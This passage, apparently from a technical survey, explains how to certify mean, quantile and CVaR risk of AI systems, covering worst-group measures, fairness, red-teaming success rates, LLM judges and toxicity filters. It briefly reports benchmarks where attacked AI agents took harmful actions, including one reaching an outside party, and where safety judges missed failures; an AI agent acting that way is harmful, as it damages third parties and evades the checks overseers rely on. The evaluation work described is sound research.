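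Groups can also differ in ways the inputs don't reveal. Suppose many people ask an assistant whether they can take ibuprofen, and the usual answer is dangerous for those with kidney disease. If those people don't mention the disease, their prompts look like everyone else's, and averaging the loss for each prompt hides the harm to them. The ordinary CVaR still covers them if they are numerous enough. Duchi and colleagues discuss the same problem in predicting whether people will reoffend, where the data may include the type of crime but not a person's income. They extend their method to allow for a limited amount of this hidden variation.

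Input-based CVaR is also harder to measure, because a developer sees only one loss per request, not the prompt's average loss. Running each prompt several times helps, but chance still inflates the estimate. For the first assistant, one run per prompt gives an estimated CVaR of 1 at level 0.99. Even with a very large number of prompts, the estimate is about 0.14 with ten runs per prompt and 0.044 with a hundred, more than four times the true value of 0.01. When each input is a unique person, repeated runs may be impossible.

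### Measuring the worst groups on real data

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, avoid repeated runs by predicting the average loss. The developer first chooses the attributes $Z$ that may define a group, such as age, race or location. The measure is the CVaR of $E[L \mid Z]$, which they estimate in four steps.

1. On one part of the data, train a regression model to predict the loss from $Z$.
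2. On the other part, average the highest predictions, for example the top 10%.
3. Correct for prediction error by adding the average gap between actual and predicted losses in that top 10%.
4. Swap the roles of the parts and average the results.

Adding attributes to $Z$ can raise the measure but never lower it. With no attributes, the measure is the mean loss. With the full input and the correct answer, it is the ordinary CVaR, provided the model's output is fixed by its input.

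One of their tests concerns warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. On data from 4,788 patients, they compared a linear model with three others, allowing groups to depend on every recorded feature. The linear model did about as well as the others, even for the worst groups making up 5% of patients. However, every model's loss in these groups was far above its average, up to six times as high.

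In a second test, models had to sort satellite images into 62 categories of land use. Li and colleagues compared ordinary image networks with models based on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They scored the models by cross-entropy, a loss that has no upper limit and is highest for confident wrong answers.

| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Mean loss, 2002–2013 | Mean loss in worst 10% groups | Mean loss, 2016–2018 |
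|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based, first version | 47% | 2.84 | 3.47 | 2.85 |
| ResNet-18 | 48% | 2.84 | 5.05 | 3.36 |
| CLIP-based, second version | 51% | 3.07 | 3.54 | 3.08 |
| VGG-11 | 51% | 3.06 | 6.07 | 3.68 |

In each pair, the models had almost equal accuracy and mean loss on the older images, but the CLIP-based model did much better in the worst groups. It also had the lower loss on the newer images, which were not used in the estimate. Part of the difference may come from confidence rather than accuracy. Li and colleagues note that another network, DenseNet, had extreme losses because it was overconfident when wrong. Their regression model underestimated the most extreme losses, more so for DenseNet than for CLIP.

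Instead of fixing the size of a group, a developer can fix the highest acceptable mean loss, $\bar\ell$, and look for the smallest size at which every group meets it:

$$m^* = \inf\{m : \mathrm{CVaR}_{1-m}(E[L \mid Z]) \le \bar\ell\}.$$

Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness, and a smaller value is better. In the running example, if any set of requests counts as a group and the highest acceptable loss is 0.2, $m^*$ is about 3.7%, because the worst 367 requests have a mean loss just under 0.2 and the worst 366 just over it. For the satellite models, a loss limit of 3.5 gives a threshold of at most 10% for the first CLIP-based model and more than 10% for ResNet-18. Very small thresholds are hard to establish because the estimate then depends on only a few cases.

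### When the mix of users changes

A permitted reweighting can also describe a later change in traffic. If no kind of case becomes more than $1/(1-\beta)$ times as common as it was originally, the mean loss after the change is at most $c$. With $\beta = 0.9$, for example, medical questions could grow from 2% to 20% of traffic. If only the mix of prompts changes and the losses on each prompt stay the same, the input-based CVaR gives a bound at least as tight. The assistant with a 1% chance of failure on every prompt would keep a mean loss of 0.01 under any mix.

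The certificate does not bound CVaR after the mix of requests changes. Take the system with a CVaR of 0.2 at level 0.9 that fails only for one group, which sends 2% of requests. If the group's share grows to 20%, the mean loss rises from 0.02 to 0.2, which is the certificate's limit. But CVaR at 0.9 rises from 0.2 to 1, because the worst 10% of cases are now all failures.

To bound CVaR after the mix of cases changes, a developer needs to certify it at a higher level before the change. If the change multiplies each case's share by at most $k$, and taking the worst $1-\beta$ of the new mix multiplies it by at most $1/(1-\beta)$, the combined multiplier is at most $k/(1-\beta)$. The new CVaR at level $\beta$ is therefore at most the original CVaR at level $1-(1-\beta)/k$. For example, to cover CVaR at 0.9 after a change with $k=10$, the developer needs to certify the original CVaR at 0.99.

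Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study other limits on how far the distribution may move. One version caps the average squared multiplier, $E[W^2]$, instead of the largest multiplier. With a cap of $1/(1-\beta)$, it permits every reweighting that CVaR permits, plus some that multiply a few cases by more. The highest mean loss is then

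$$\min_t\Big\{t + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta}}\sqrt{E\big[(L-t)_+^2\big]}\Big\}.$$

This formula squares the excess losses, so it is more sensitive than CVaR to the severity of the very worst cases. At $\beta = 0.99$ it gives about 0.635 in the running example, slightly above the CVaR of 0.60. The update that traded moderate errors for severe ones inside the worst 1% raises this measure to about 0.76, although it left CVaR unchanged.

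Multiplying the probabilities of existing inputs cannot add inputs that the original distribution lacks, and an attacker who repeats one failing prompt can exceed any cap on the multiplier. Mansouri found that a classifier recognised 93.2% of a set of waterbirds against water backgrounds, but only 40.6% of the same birds against land. A certificate based only on pictures with water backgrounds would not cover pictures with land backgrounds.

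### CVaR as a measure of fairness

Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, proposed CVaR as a measure of how fairly a model treats different groups of people. They divide people by a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, and compute the mean loss of each group. They then take the CVaR of these group means. Suppose five equally weighted groups have mean losses of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20:

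| Level $\beta$ | Groups in the tail | CVaR of the group means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all five | 0.058 |
| 0.6 | the worst two | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | the worst one | 0.20 |

The two ends of the scale correspond to well-known principles of justice. At level 0 with equal weights, only the average over groups matters, as in John Harsanyi's philosophy. At levels close to 1, only the worst-off group matters, which is John Rawls's maximin principle. Developers can choose any compromise between them, though raising the level tends to reduce accuracy. In Williamson and Menon's experiments, predictive accuracy and measured unfairness both fell as the level rose.

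Naming the groups makes it possible to protect small ones too. Williamson and Menon's method allows any weighting of the groups, so a group with 0.1% of users can count as much as one with 50%. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) uses the dual form in the same way, with a cap on how much each group's weight may grow. But somebody must choose the groups and record who belongs to them. Duchi and colleagues note that lenders in the United States may not ask applicants about race, except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules.

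Snell and colleagues bound CVaR separately inside each group because a group with a low mean loss can still have rare severe failures. Their example is a model that ranks nursery school applications, with one bound for families in a "convenient" financial position and another for families in an "inconvenient" one.

If every case counts as its own group, Williamson and Menon's measure becomes the ordinary CVaR. A common objection is that this version protects unlucky cases rather than meaningful groups. Duchi and colleagues connect the problem to "gerrymandering", since random noise may explain the high losses in the worst cases. A developer might then try to improve results for people who have only bad luck in common.

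Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for this objection in *Just Train Twice*. They trained image classifiers to minimise CVaR and checked which images were in the tail during training. In one task, telling waterbirds from landbirds, the worst group was waterbirds on land. In another, recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities, the worst group was blond men.

| | Waterbirds on land | Blond men |
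|---|---|---|
| Group's share of training images | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Tail mass in CVaR training | 20% | 0.85% |
| Accuracy in the group, ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Accuracy in the group, CVaR training | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy in the group, training with group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% |

The bird result is weak evidence because the tail was about 17 times as large as the group. Under the bound for small groups, waterbirds on land could have a mean loss about 17 times the CVaR, so a low CVaR guaranteed little about their loss. The celebrity result is stronger evidence. The tail was about as large as the group but contained only 13% of the blond men, so most of its images came from other groups.

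Some of the shortfall may come from the training procedure rather than from CVaR itself. CVaR training recomputes the tail at every step, and on the bird images, the set of images in the tail varied widely. Liu and colleagues instead selected the misclassified images once and gave them extra weight from then on, which raised accuracy to 86.7% for waterbirds on land and 81.1% for blond men.

A certificate is still valid despite this objection. If blond men make up at least a $1-\beta$ share of cases, their mean loss is at most $c$, whoever else is in the tail. But the bound may be far above their true mean loss, and a developer may lower CVaR without reducing their loss at all. Developers who already know which group they are worried about can get a tighter bound by collecting data from that group and bounding its mean loss directly.

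## How does the scoring of failures change the guarantees?

Many safety tests score each output only as a pass or a fail. Certificates for the mean, VaR and CVaR then all limit the failure rate, so a CVaR certificate guarantees nothing beyond what a certificate for the mean does.

### Pass-or-fail scoring

Suppose a failure has a loss of 1 and probability $p$, and every other output has a loss of 0. Then

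$$E[L] = p, \qquad \mathrm{VaR}_\beta = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p \le 1-\beta\\ 1 & \text{if } p > 1-\beta,\end{cases} \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta = \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{p}{1-\beta}\Big\}.$$

The first two follow directly from the definitions, and the previous section derived the third from the dual form of CVaR.

The quantile and CVaR can therefore be calculated from the mean, but not the reverse. The next table shows the 10,000 requests from the running example rescored as passes and fails at three different cutoffs.

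| What counts as a failure | Mean | VaR at 0.99 | CVaR at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of 1 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A loss of 0.5 or more | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Any error | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Failures are ten times as common in the last row as in the row above it, but CVaR is 1 in both.

Certifying CVaR doesn't reduce the amount of data needed either. With pass-or-fail losses, the CVaR test of Yeh and colleagues is easiest to pass when the threshold $t$ is 0, where it is the same as the ordinary CRC test for a mean loss of $(1-\beta)c$.

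CVaR can also be just a multiple of the mean when losses are graded. If all the nonzero losses fall in the worst $1-\beta$ fraction of outcomes, CVaR equals the mean divided by $1-\beta$. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) shows that this also holds for the losses in a sample. If an assistant made any kind of error in fewer than 1% of requests, its CVaR at 0.99 would be exactly 100 times its mean loss.

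### Coverage guarantees and attack success rates

Conformal prediction builds sets of possible answers and uses a pass-or-fail loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is the special case of CRC in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the true answer and 0 otherwise. Guaranteeing 95% coverage therefore means guaranteeing that the mean loss is at most 0.05.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's change in blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and wrong for every patient under 25, if those under 25 make up at most 5% of patients. Requiring 99.5% coverage overall is enough to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients, because $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$. This is the group bound of the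 previous section with $\beta = 0.9$ and $c = 0.05$.

The stricter requirement makes the ranges much wider. Barber and colleagues prove that any method that protects all such groups, whatever the data distribution, gives ranges essentially as wide on average. They avoid this by protecting only certain groups, such as patients with similar characteristics.

In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. It is also the mean of a pass-or-fail loss, so it counts an embarrassing answer and a dangerous one equally if both pass the cutoff. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 used this rate.

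In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) graded the actions of AI agents on a seven-level scale. The level depends on whether the agent's worst action was reversible, whether it affected anyone else, and whether it gave somebody new access. The top level is for chains of increasingly harmful actions. For one model, GPT-4o mini, a defence lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, while the number of episodes in the top two levels rose from one to three out of about 50. That rise could easily be chance, but the attack success rate would not have shown it even if it were real, because it counts all successful attacks equally.

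In a separate test, another defence cut the attack success rate from 40% to 0%. One episode still ended with an action that reached an outside party, which the benchmark's success check did not cover.

The rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The 89% rate counted a harmful request as a success if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% rate used a single response per request. Both rates are means of a loss between 0 and 1, but the losses are defined differently.

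### Why training on the worst cases can change nothing

Researchers found the same collapse when they tried to train classifiers to do better on their worst cases. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so its error rate is the mean of a pass-or-fail loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues (*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, 2016) studied a training method that minimises the highest error rate that any moderate reweighting of the data can produce. They proved that this worst-case error ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, except that all classifiers with a worst-case error of 1 tie.

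*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to CVaR with a shorter proof. For a classifier with error rate $p$, CVaR is $\min\{1, p/(1-\beta)\}$, which never falls as $p$ rises. So the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR, and training for CVaR can't find a better one.

This proof assumes that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Zhai and colleagues avoid the collapse by choosing at random among several models. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and at least four of them are right on every input. Picking one at random for each request keeps the accuracy at 90% and limits the chance of a wrong answer to 20% on any input. If each input is scored by its chance of a wrong answer, the CVaR at 0.9 is 0.2, compared with 1 for a single model.

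That 0.2 is the input-based CVaR from the previous section. If each answer is scored separately, 10% are still wrong and CVaR is still 1. Randomising spreads the same number of failures over more inputs, which may be fairer but prevents none of them. In experiments on four datasets, Zhai and colleagues' ensembles had a lower input-based CVaR than single models when the tail was small, but were less accurate on the majority of cases.

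Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, showed that the collapse also affects quantiles and several other measures. But right-or-wrong error is hard to optimise, so developers usually train on a graded substitute, such as cross-entropy. Holland constructs a case with two classifiers in which the one that makes fewer errors has the higher maximum substitute loss, so training for the worst cases picks the less accurate classifier.

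If the model is flexible enough to represent any classifier, minimizing many measures of a substitute loss still gives the lowest error rate. Holland's proof of this does not cover CVaR, which ignores differences among losses below the tail. So training on the CVaR of a substitute loss can produce a different classifier than ordinary training does. But Zhai and colleagues' result implies that this classifier can have a lower CVaR of actual errors than the ordinary one only if it also makes fewer errors overall.

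### Caps and stretched scales

Graded scores avoid the collapse, but someone must decide how much worse one failure is than another. Multiplying every loss by the same number makes no real difference, because all three measures change by the same factor, but stretching one part of the scale more than another can change which system looks safer.

Suppose that in 10,000 requests each, system R has 10 severe failures and no other errors, while system S has 40 moderate errors and no severe failures. A severe failure has a loss of 1. The team first gives a moderate error a loss of 0.5, then decides that 0.05 is more realistic.

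| | System R | System S | Lower (better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, moderate error = 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 | R |
| Mean, moderate error = 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | S |
| CVaR at 0.99, moderate error = 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | R |
| CVaR at 0.99, moderate error = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.02 | S |
| VaR at 0.997, moderate error = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | R |
| VaR at 0.997, moderate error = 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | R |

The mean and CVaR favour R if a moderate error is more than a quarter as bad as a severe failure, and S if it is less. The quantile simply moves with the scale. For any continuous increasing function $g$,

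$$\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(g(L)) = g(\mathrm{VaR}_\beta(L)),$$

because stretching the scale leaves the requests in the same order. The ranking by VaR therefore doesn't depend on the scale, although it still depends on the level.

A cap on the loss is an extreme case of this problem, since it records every loss above the cap as the same value. Suppose 19 of the 20 severe failures in the running example each harm one person, and the last harms a thousand. On a scale that stops at 1, all 20 have a loss of 1. If the scale went up to 1,000, the last failure alone would raise CVaR at 0.99 from 0.60 to 10.59.

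Raising the cap increases the number of calibration cases needed, because CRC treats the next case as if it had the largest possible loss, $B$. With $B = 1$, a developer can certify a mean loss of 0.0105 from 95 calibration cases if all their losses are 0. With $B = 1{,}000$ and the same target, the minimum is 95,238 cases. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 so that they fit between 0 and 1 doesn't reduce this number, because the target must shrink by the same factor. If the target stayed at 0.0105, a system that harmed one person on every request could pass, because its mean loss would be only 0.001.

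### A separate loss for catastrophes

A developer can avoid deciding how many mild errors equal a catastrophe by giving catastrophes a separate loss, which is 1 if an output meets a written definition of catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The mean of this loss is the catastrophe rate, so a guarantee on the mean directly limits that rate.

The developer can keep the ordinary graded loss as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to control several losses at once by running CRC separately for each, with its own target, and deploying the most cautious of the resulting settings. An assistant could then be certified to have a mean loss of at most 0.01 for ordinary harm and a catastrophe rate of at most one in 100,000. The method requires, as ordinary CRC does, that extra caution never raise any of the losses.

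If $k$ of $n$ calibration cases are catastrophes at the chosen setting, the CRC test for this rate is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \frac{1}{100{,}000}.$$

If no catastrophe is observed, $n$ must be at least 99,999. One catastrophe raises the minimum to 199,999. A developer with 10,000 cases can't certify any rate below one in 10,001, however safe the system is.

CRC's guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. A developer who wants 95% confidence about one fixed system needs more data, about 300,000 independent cases without a catastrophe, by the counting argument used earlier for quantiles.

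The definition of a catastrophe matters as much as the data. Under a binary loss, an output that falls just short of the definition has a loss of 0, so a system could produce any number of near-catastrophes without affecting the certificate. Keeping a guarantee on the graded loss as well limits how common they can be.

### Errors in the scores

So far, every output has had its correct score. In practice, developers often use another AI model as a judge. Let TPR be the share of true failures that the judge flags, and FPR the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

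$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot p + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-p).$$

In one example, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

Wan and colleagues ran eight automatic evaluators on the same 520 responses from Llama 3 under attack. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator, while a human annotator's labels gave 5.0%. The rate also depended on the cutoff for counting a response as harmful. One judge scored responses from two models on a scale of 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

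A judge can estimate the average failure rate about right while missing most of the failures. Among 1,040 responses, the annotator found 48 successful attacks and OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 58 responses, but only 13 responses were on both lists. The classifier missed 35 successful attacks, 23 of which were responses to requests for misinformation, which it has no category for. Many of its false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons. The annotator's labels may also contain errors, because they came from one person who could not always check whether a claim was false.

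Two methods correct for a judge's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) compares the failure rate measured by the judge with a limit adjusted so that passing is evidence about the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the true rate by combining a few expert labels with many labels from the judge.

Such corrections become very hard for rare failures. Suppose a judge catches 90% of catastrophes and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. The measured rate is then 0.001009 if one output in 100,000 is catastrophic, and 0.001 if none are. To tell these cases apart, the developer must know the false-alarm rate to within about 1% of its value. Labelling roughly 12 million harmless outputs would only reduce the standard error of the estimated false-alarm rate to the size of the difference between the two measured rates.

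Having experts check every output that the judge flags, about 100 in every 100,000, takes less work. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the catastrophes that the judge missed. To estimate how many it misses, the developer needs to test it on a varied set of known catastrophes, which may not exist for rare failures.

### Calibrating a toxicity filter

A developer may have automatic scores for every response but human scores for only a few. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the human scores to set a threshold on the automatic scores. The method has five steps.

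1. Generate many responses to each calibration prompt, and drop those that are of low quality or too similar to others.
2. Keep the responses whose machine score for toxicity is below a threshold $\lambda$.
3. Set the prompt's loss to the highest human score among the responses kept, or to 0 if none remain. Raising $\lambda$ keeps more responses, so it can never lower this loss.
4. At each $\lambda$, estimate VaR or CVaR from the sorted losses and add a margin for sampling error.
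5. Deploy the highest $\lambda$ for which this upper bound meets the target, both there and at every lower threshold.

The deployed system generates responses to a new prompt until one has a machine score below the threshold. It can show any response that passes, because the calibration step used the loss of the worst passing response.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts, with 40 Llama 2 7B responses to each. Collecting human scores on this scale would have been expensive, so they used the toxicity classifier Detoxify as the "human". For the machine score, they retrained Detoxify on three biased samples. The rank correlation between the machine and "human" scores was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on the sample. They set the threshold on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, with CVaR levels from 0.5 to 0.9 and targets from 0.15 to 0.35.

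The average CVaR on the test prompts stayed within the target. Chen and colleagues also tried two bounds of the more general kind that Snell and colleagues use. These met the target too, but they were stricter than necessary, so the system had to generate more responses before one passed. The difference grew with the CVaR level. The closer the machine score was to the "human" one, the fewer responses the system had to generate.

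The method controls the "human" score even when the machine score disagrees with it, but a poor machine score makes the filter reject more responses, which takes more computing time. The proof is asymptotic, so the stated confidence is exact only as the calibration set grows toward infinity, and later work found that the method can fall short of it in small samples. The proof also assumes that the losses vary continuously, which rules out pass-or-fail scores.

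Even when the guarantee holds, the targets allow some toxic answers. By the CVaR bound on severe failures, a target of 0.15 at level 0.9 allows responses with a "human" score of 1 to up to 1.5% of prompts.

These guarantees cover toxicity only as Detoxify scores it, and in the experiment it scored each response without its prompt. If a prompt asks whether some ethnic group is inferior and the model answers "Yes, of course", the response looks harmless on its own. It would probably get a low score and add almost nothing to the loss. The filter would probably let it through too, because the machine score comes from a retrained copy of the same classifier. Real human raters would help with this example, but the guarantee would still not cover anything they missed.

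A bound on how often the reference score misses harm would extend the guarantee to the harm itself. Let $H$ be the true harm and $r$ the reference score, both between 0 and 1, and let $m$ be the share of cases in which $H$ is greater than $r$. The true harm is at most $r$ plus the missed part, which is never more than 1 and is nonzero only in a share $m$ of cases. Because CVaR is subadditive,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(H) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(r) + \min\Big\{1,\ \frac{m}{1-\beta}\Big\}.$$

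If the reference score misses harm in 1% of cases, a certified CVaR of 0.15 at level 0.9 guarantees only that the true CVaR is at most 0.25. At level 0.99, the same misses could fill the whole tail, so the certificate would not limit the true CVaR. The mean is less sensitive because the misses can raise it by at most 0.01. A developer can estimate the miss rate $m$ only by having people carefully check a sample of outputs, including some that the reference score rates as harmless.

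## How far apart are the three measures on real models?

In 2022 Snell and colleagues certified the mean, VaR and CVaR of one image-labelling system, apparently in the first experiment to do so. The certified CVaR was more than five times the certified mean. Part of the difference reflects how the system fails, but much of it comes from having only 500 calibration images.

### One labelling system, three certificates

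The system lists which of 80 kinds of object appear in a photograph from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. A neural network scores each kind, and the system lists those that score above a threshold. The loss is half the share of kinds that are present but missed, plus half the share of kinds that are absent but listed. A system that lists nothing or everything therefore has a loss of 0.5 on every image.

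In each of 1,000 trials, Snell and colleagues drew 500 calibration images and 1,500 test images and compared 500 thresholds. They set $\delta = 0.05$ and used level 0.9 for both VaR and CVaR, so the tail is the worst 10% of images.

Snell and colleagues compute all three certificates from the lower bound on the distribution function $F$ described earlier. To build that bound, they sort the 500 calibration losses. The true share of images with a loss at or below the $i$-th smallest is unknown, but how far it is likely to be from $i/500$ is the same for every model. A developer can therefore compute a lower limit on the true share at each rank, with all 500 limits very likely to hold at once. These limits form a staircase beneath $F$. Any share of images left above the top step is assigned the worst possible loss, 1.

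| Threshold chosen for the lowest certified | Mean | VaR at 0.9 | CVaR at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.088 | 0.203 | 0.472 |
| VaR | 0.101 | 0.179 | 0.460 |
| CVaR | 0.107 | 0.190 | 0.453 |

The first row's mean looks good, but its certified CVaR of 0.472 is barely better than the 0.5 that a system would get by listing nothing.

Choosing the threshold by its CVaR helped only a little here, lowering certified CVaR by 4% while raising the certified mean by about 22%. The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, where certified CVaR fell from 0.664 to 0.627 and the certified mean more than doubled, from 0.156 to 0.353. It was better on Go Emotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions, where certified CVaR fell from 0.700 to 0.570 and the certified mean rose from 0.147 to 0.241.

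### How much of the gap is real?

Snell and colleagues also measured the losses on the test images and tried several ways of computing each bound. The next table gives the lowest certificate for each measure.

| Measure | Best certificate | Observed on test images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.048 | 1.1 |
| VaR at 0.9 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 1.3 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | 0.419 | 0.207 | 2.0 |

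The observed CVaR is about four times the observed mean, and this gap is real tail risk. The certified CVaR is higher still because its bound is loose. By the CVaR bound on severe failures, the certified value of 0.419 allows a loss of 0.5 or more on up to 8.4% of images, while the observed value of 0.207 would allow about 4.1%.

CVaR has the loosest certificate because it depends most on losses too rare to appear in the calibration set. Splitting the 5% error probability among 500 thresholds leaves one in 10,000 for each. If 1.8% of all images had losses above a given value, the chance that a sample of 500 would include none of them would be about one in 10,000. The bound must therefore allow for at least 1.8% of images having losses worse than any observed, and it counts each as a loss of 1. These images make up 18% of the tail, so they contribute at least 0.18 of the certified 0.419. With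 a single threshold fixed in advance, the same calculation gives 0.6% of images and a contribution of 0.06.

A loss of 1 is also far worse than this system is likely to produce, since it means missing every object in the image and listing every object that isn't there. A developer could prevent such a loss by never listing more than ten objects, which would cap the loss at about 0.6 and shrink the contribution from unseen images accordingly.

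The choice of statistical method matters even more. One method lowers the observed distribution function by the same amount at every position, about 0.096 with 500 images and 500 thresholds. This leaves no useful bound on the top 9.6% of positions, nearly the whole 10% tail, so the method could only certify that CVaR was at most 0.971. A variant that bounds 50 positions separately needs a shift of about 0.115, which is larger than the entire tail. It could only certify that CVaR was at most 1, which is true of every system. Because this bound was the same for every threshold, it gave no basis for choosing one, and the threshold selected had an observed CVaR of 0.5, the same as listing everything or nothing.

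The best method for CVaR makes the shift smaller near the top, where the position of a sorted loss is less uncertain, and ignores ranks below the tail. Its CVaR certificate never failed in 1,000 trials, although the guarantee allowed up to 50 failures on average. Converting a certificate for one measure into a certificate for another worked less well than bounding the second measure directly. For example, Markov's inequality converted a certified mean of 0.097 into a certified VaR of 0.968, while the observed VaR was 0.154.

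The running example shows the same contrast. Suppose 10,000 calibration losses happen to match the table exactly. The uniform shift at 95% confidence is then 0.0122, which exceeds the 1% tail, so that method certifies a CVaR of 1 at level 0.99. But if the scale has only the four values in the table, the developer can simply count. Twenty losses of 1 in 10,000 imply, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at most about 0.29%. No other loss exceeds 0.5, so

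$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.99} \le 0.29 \times 1 + 0.71 \times 0.5 \approx 0.65,$$

close to the true 0.60. Here a coarse scale helps, because no loss can fall between 0.5 and 1.

No method can make up for too few cases. By the counting argument used earlier for quantiles, 500 cases without a severe failure can't rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of about 0.6%. Any certificate based on those cases at that confidence level must therefore allow for a CVaR of about 0.60 at level 0.99.

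### Tighter bounds in 2026

In September 2026 Shi and colleagues reported much smaller gaps with their occupancy method. The method builds on the equally likely bin counts described earlier and uses the calibration losses as the bin edges.

1. Draw many random sets of bin counts for the new batch.
2. In each, round every new loss up to the top of its bin and compute the batch's CVaR.
3. Take the 90th percentile of the results as the bound (for 90% confidence).
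4. Deploy the least cautious setting whose bound meets the target.

The experiments used 200 calibration cases and test batches of 500 new cases, and each was repeated 1,000 times. The loss is the fraction of true pixels or labels that the system misses, and the target is a CVaR of at most 0.4 at level 0.8. In the next table, the gap is the average distance between the target and the CVaR of the test batch. A large gap means the system was more conservative than necessary. Coverage, the share of trials in which the batch met the target, should be at least 0.9.

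| Data | Gap, best earlier bound | Gap, occupancy method | Coverage, occupancy method | Coverage, L-statistic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp images | 0.324 | 0.120 | 0.935 | 0.844 |
| MS-COCO | 0.325 | 0.082 | 0.959 | 0.841 |
| Go Emotions | 0.336 | 0.139 | 0.925 | 0.844 |

With the best earlier bound, the one that did best for Snell and colleagues, a developer who asked for a CVaR of at most 0.4 on MS-COCO got about 0.075. Because of this extra caution, the model listed an average of 6.8 objects per image, compared with 3.3 under the occupancy method. On Go Emotions, the occupancy method shortened the average list from 11.1 emotions to 5.4.

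Chen and colleagues used the L-statistic method for their toxicity filter in 2025. When Shi and colleagues tested the method, its coverage was about 84% instead of 90%, partly because of how they tested it. The method bounds the long-run CVaR, but they checked the bound against the CVaR of batches of 500, which also varies by chance. Under a normal approximation, a bound with exactly 90% confidence for the long-run value would hold in only about 86% of such batches. The remaining shortfall is about two percentage points.

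The occupancy method's guarantee limits the average loss of the worst 100 cases in the next batch of 500, not the CVaR of the underlying distribution. Shi and colleagues also describe a version for an unlimited number of new cases.

Their proof has a gap when the measure is CVaR. The bin counts are equally likely when averaged over all possible calibration sets, but not once the calibration losses are known. For instance, if the largest calibration loss is unusually low, more new losses than usual will exceed it. This doesn't affect the proof for VaR, because the bin counts that give a high VaR are the same for every calibration set. The bin counts that give a high CVaR depend on the calibration losses, and the proof doesn't address this. The measured coverage is consistent with the claimed 90%, so the claim may well be true, but the evidence for CVaR is mainly experimental.

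### What a CVaR limit cost a battery operator

A certificate that takes little compute can still be hard to satisfy. Yeh and colleagues tested their CVaR procedure on a simulated battery that buys electricity when prices are low and sells it when they are high. A neural network predicts the next 24 hours of prices, and an optimiser plans when to charge and discharge. The dial $\lambda$ scales the whole plan, from 0 (no trading) to 1 (the full plan). The loss is the money lost on a day's trading, so it is negative on profitable days.

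The next table gives the average daily score, with the observed CVaR in brackets. The score is profit minus small penalties for battery wear and for moving away from half charge. All figures are averages over ten trained models.

| Limit on CVaR | Level 0.9 | Level 0.95 | Level 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 (1.6) | 4.3 (1.6) | 1.8 (1.3) |
| 5 | 21.3 (3.9) | 10.7 (4.0) | 4.5 (3.3) |
| 10 | 35.6 (7.0) | 21.5 (8.1) | 9.0 (6.6) |

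Tightening the limit from 10 to 2 at level 0.9 reduced the average score by about three quarters. Raising the level from 0.9 to 0.99 while keeping the limit at 10 reduced it by almost the same amount. The individual figures are uncertain, with standard deviations across models of roughly 20% to 40%, but the pattern is regular.

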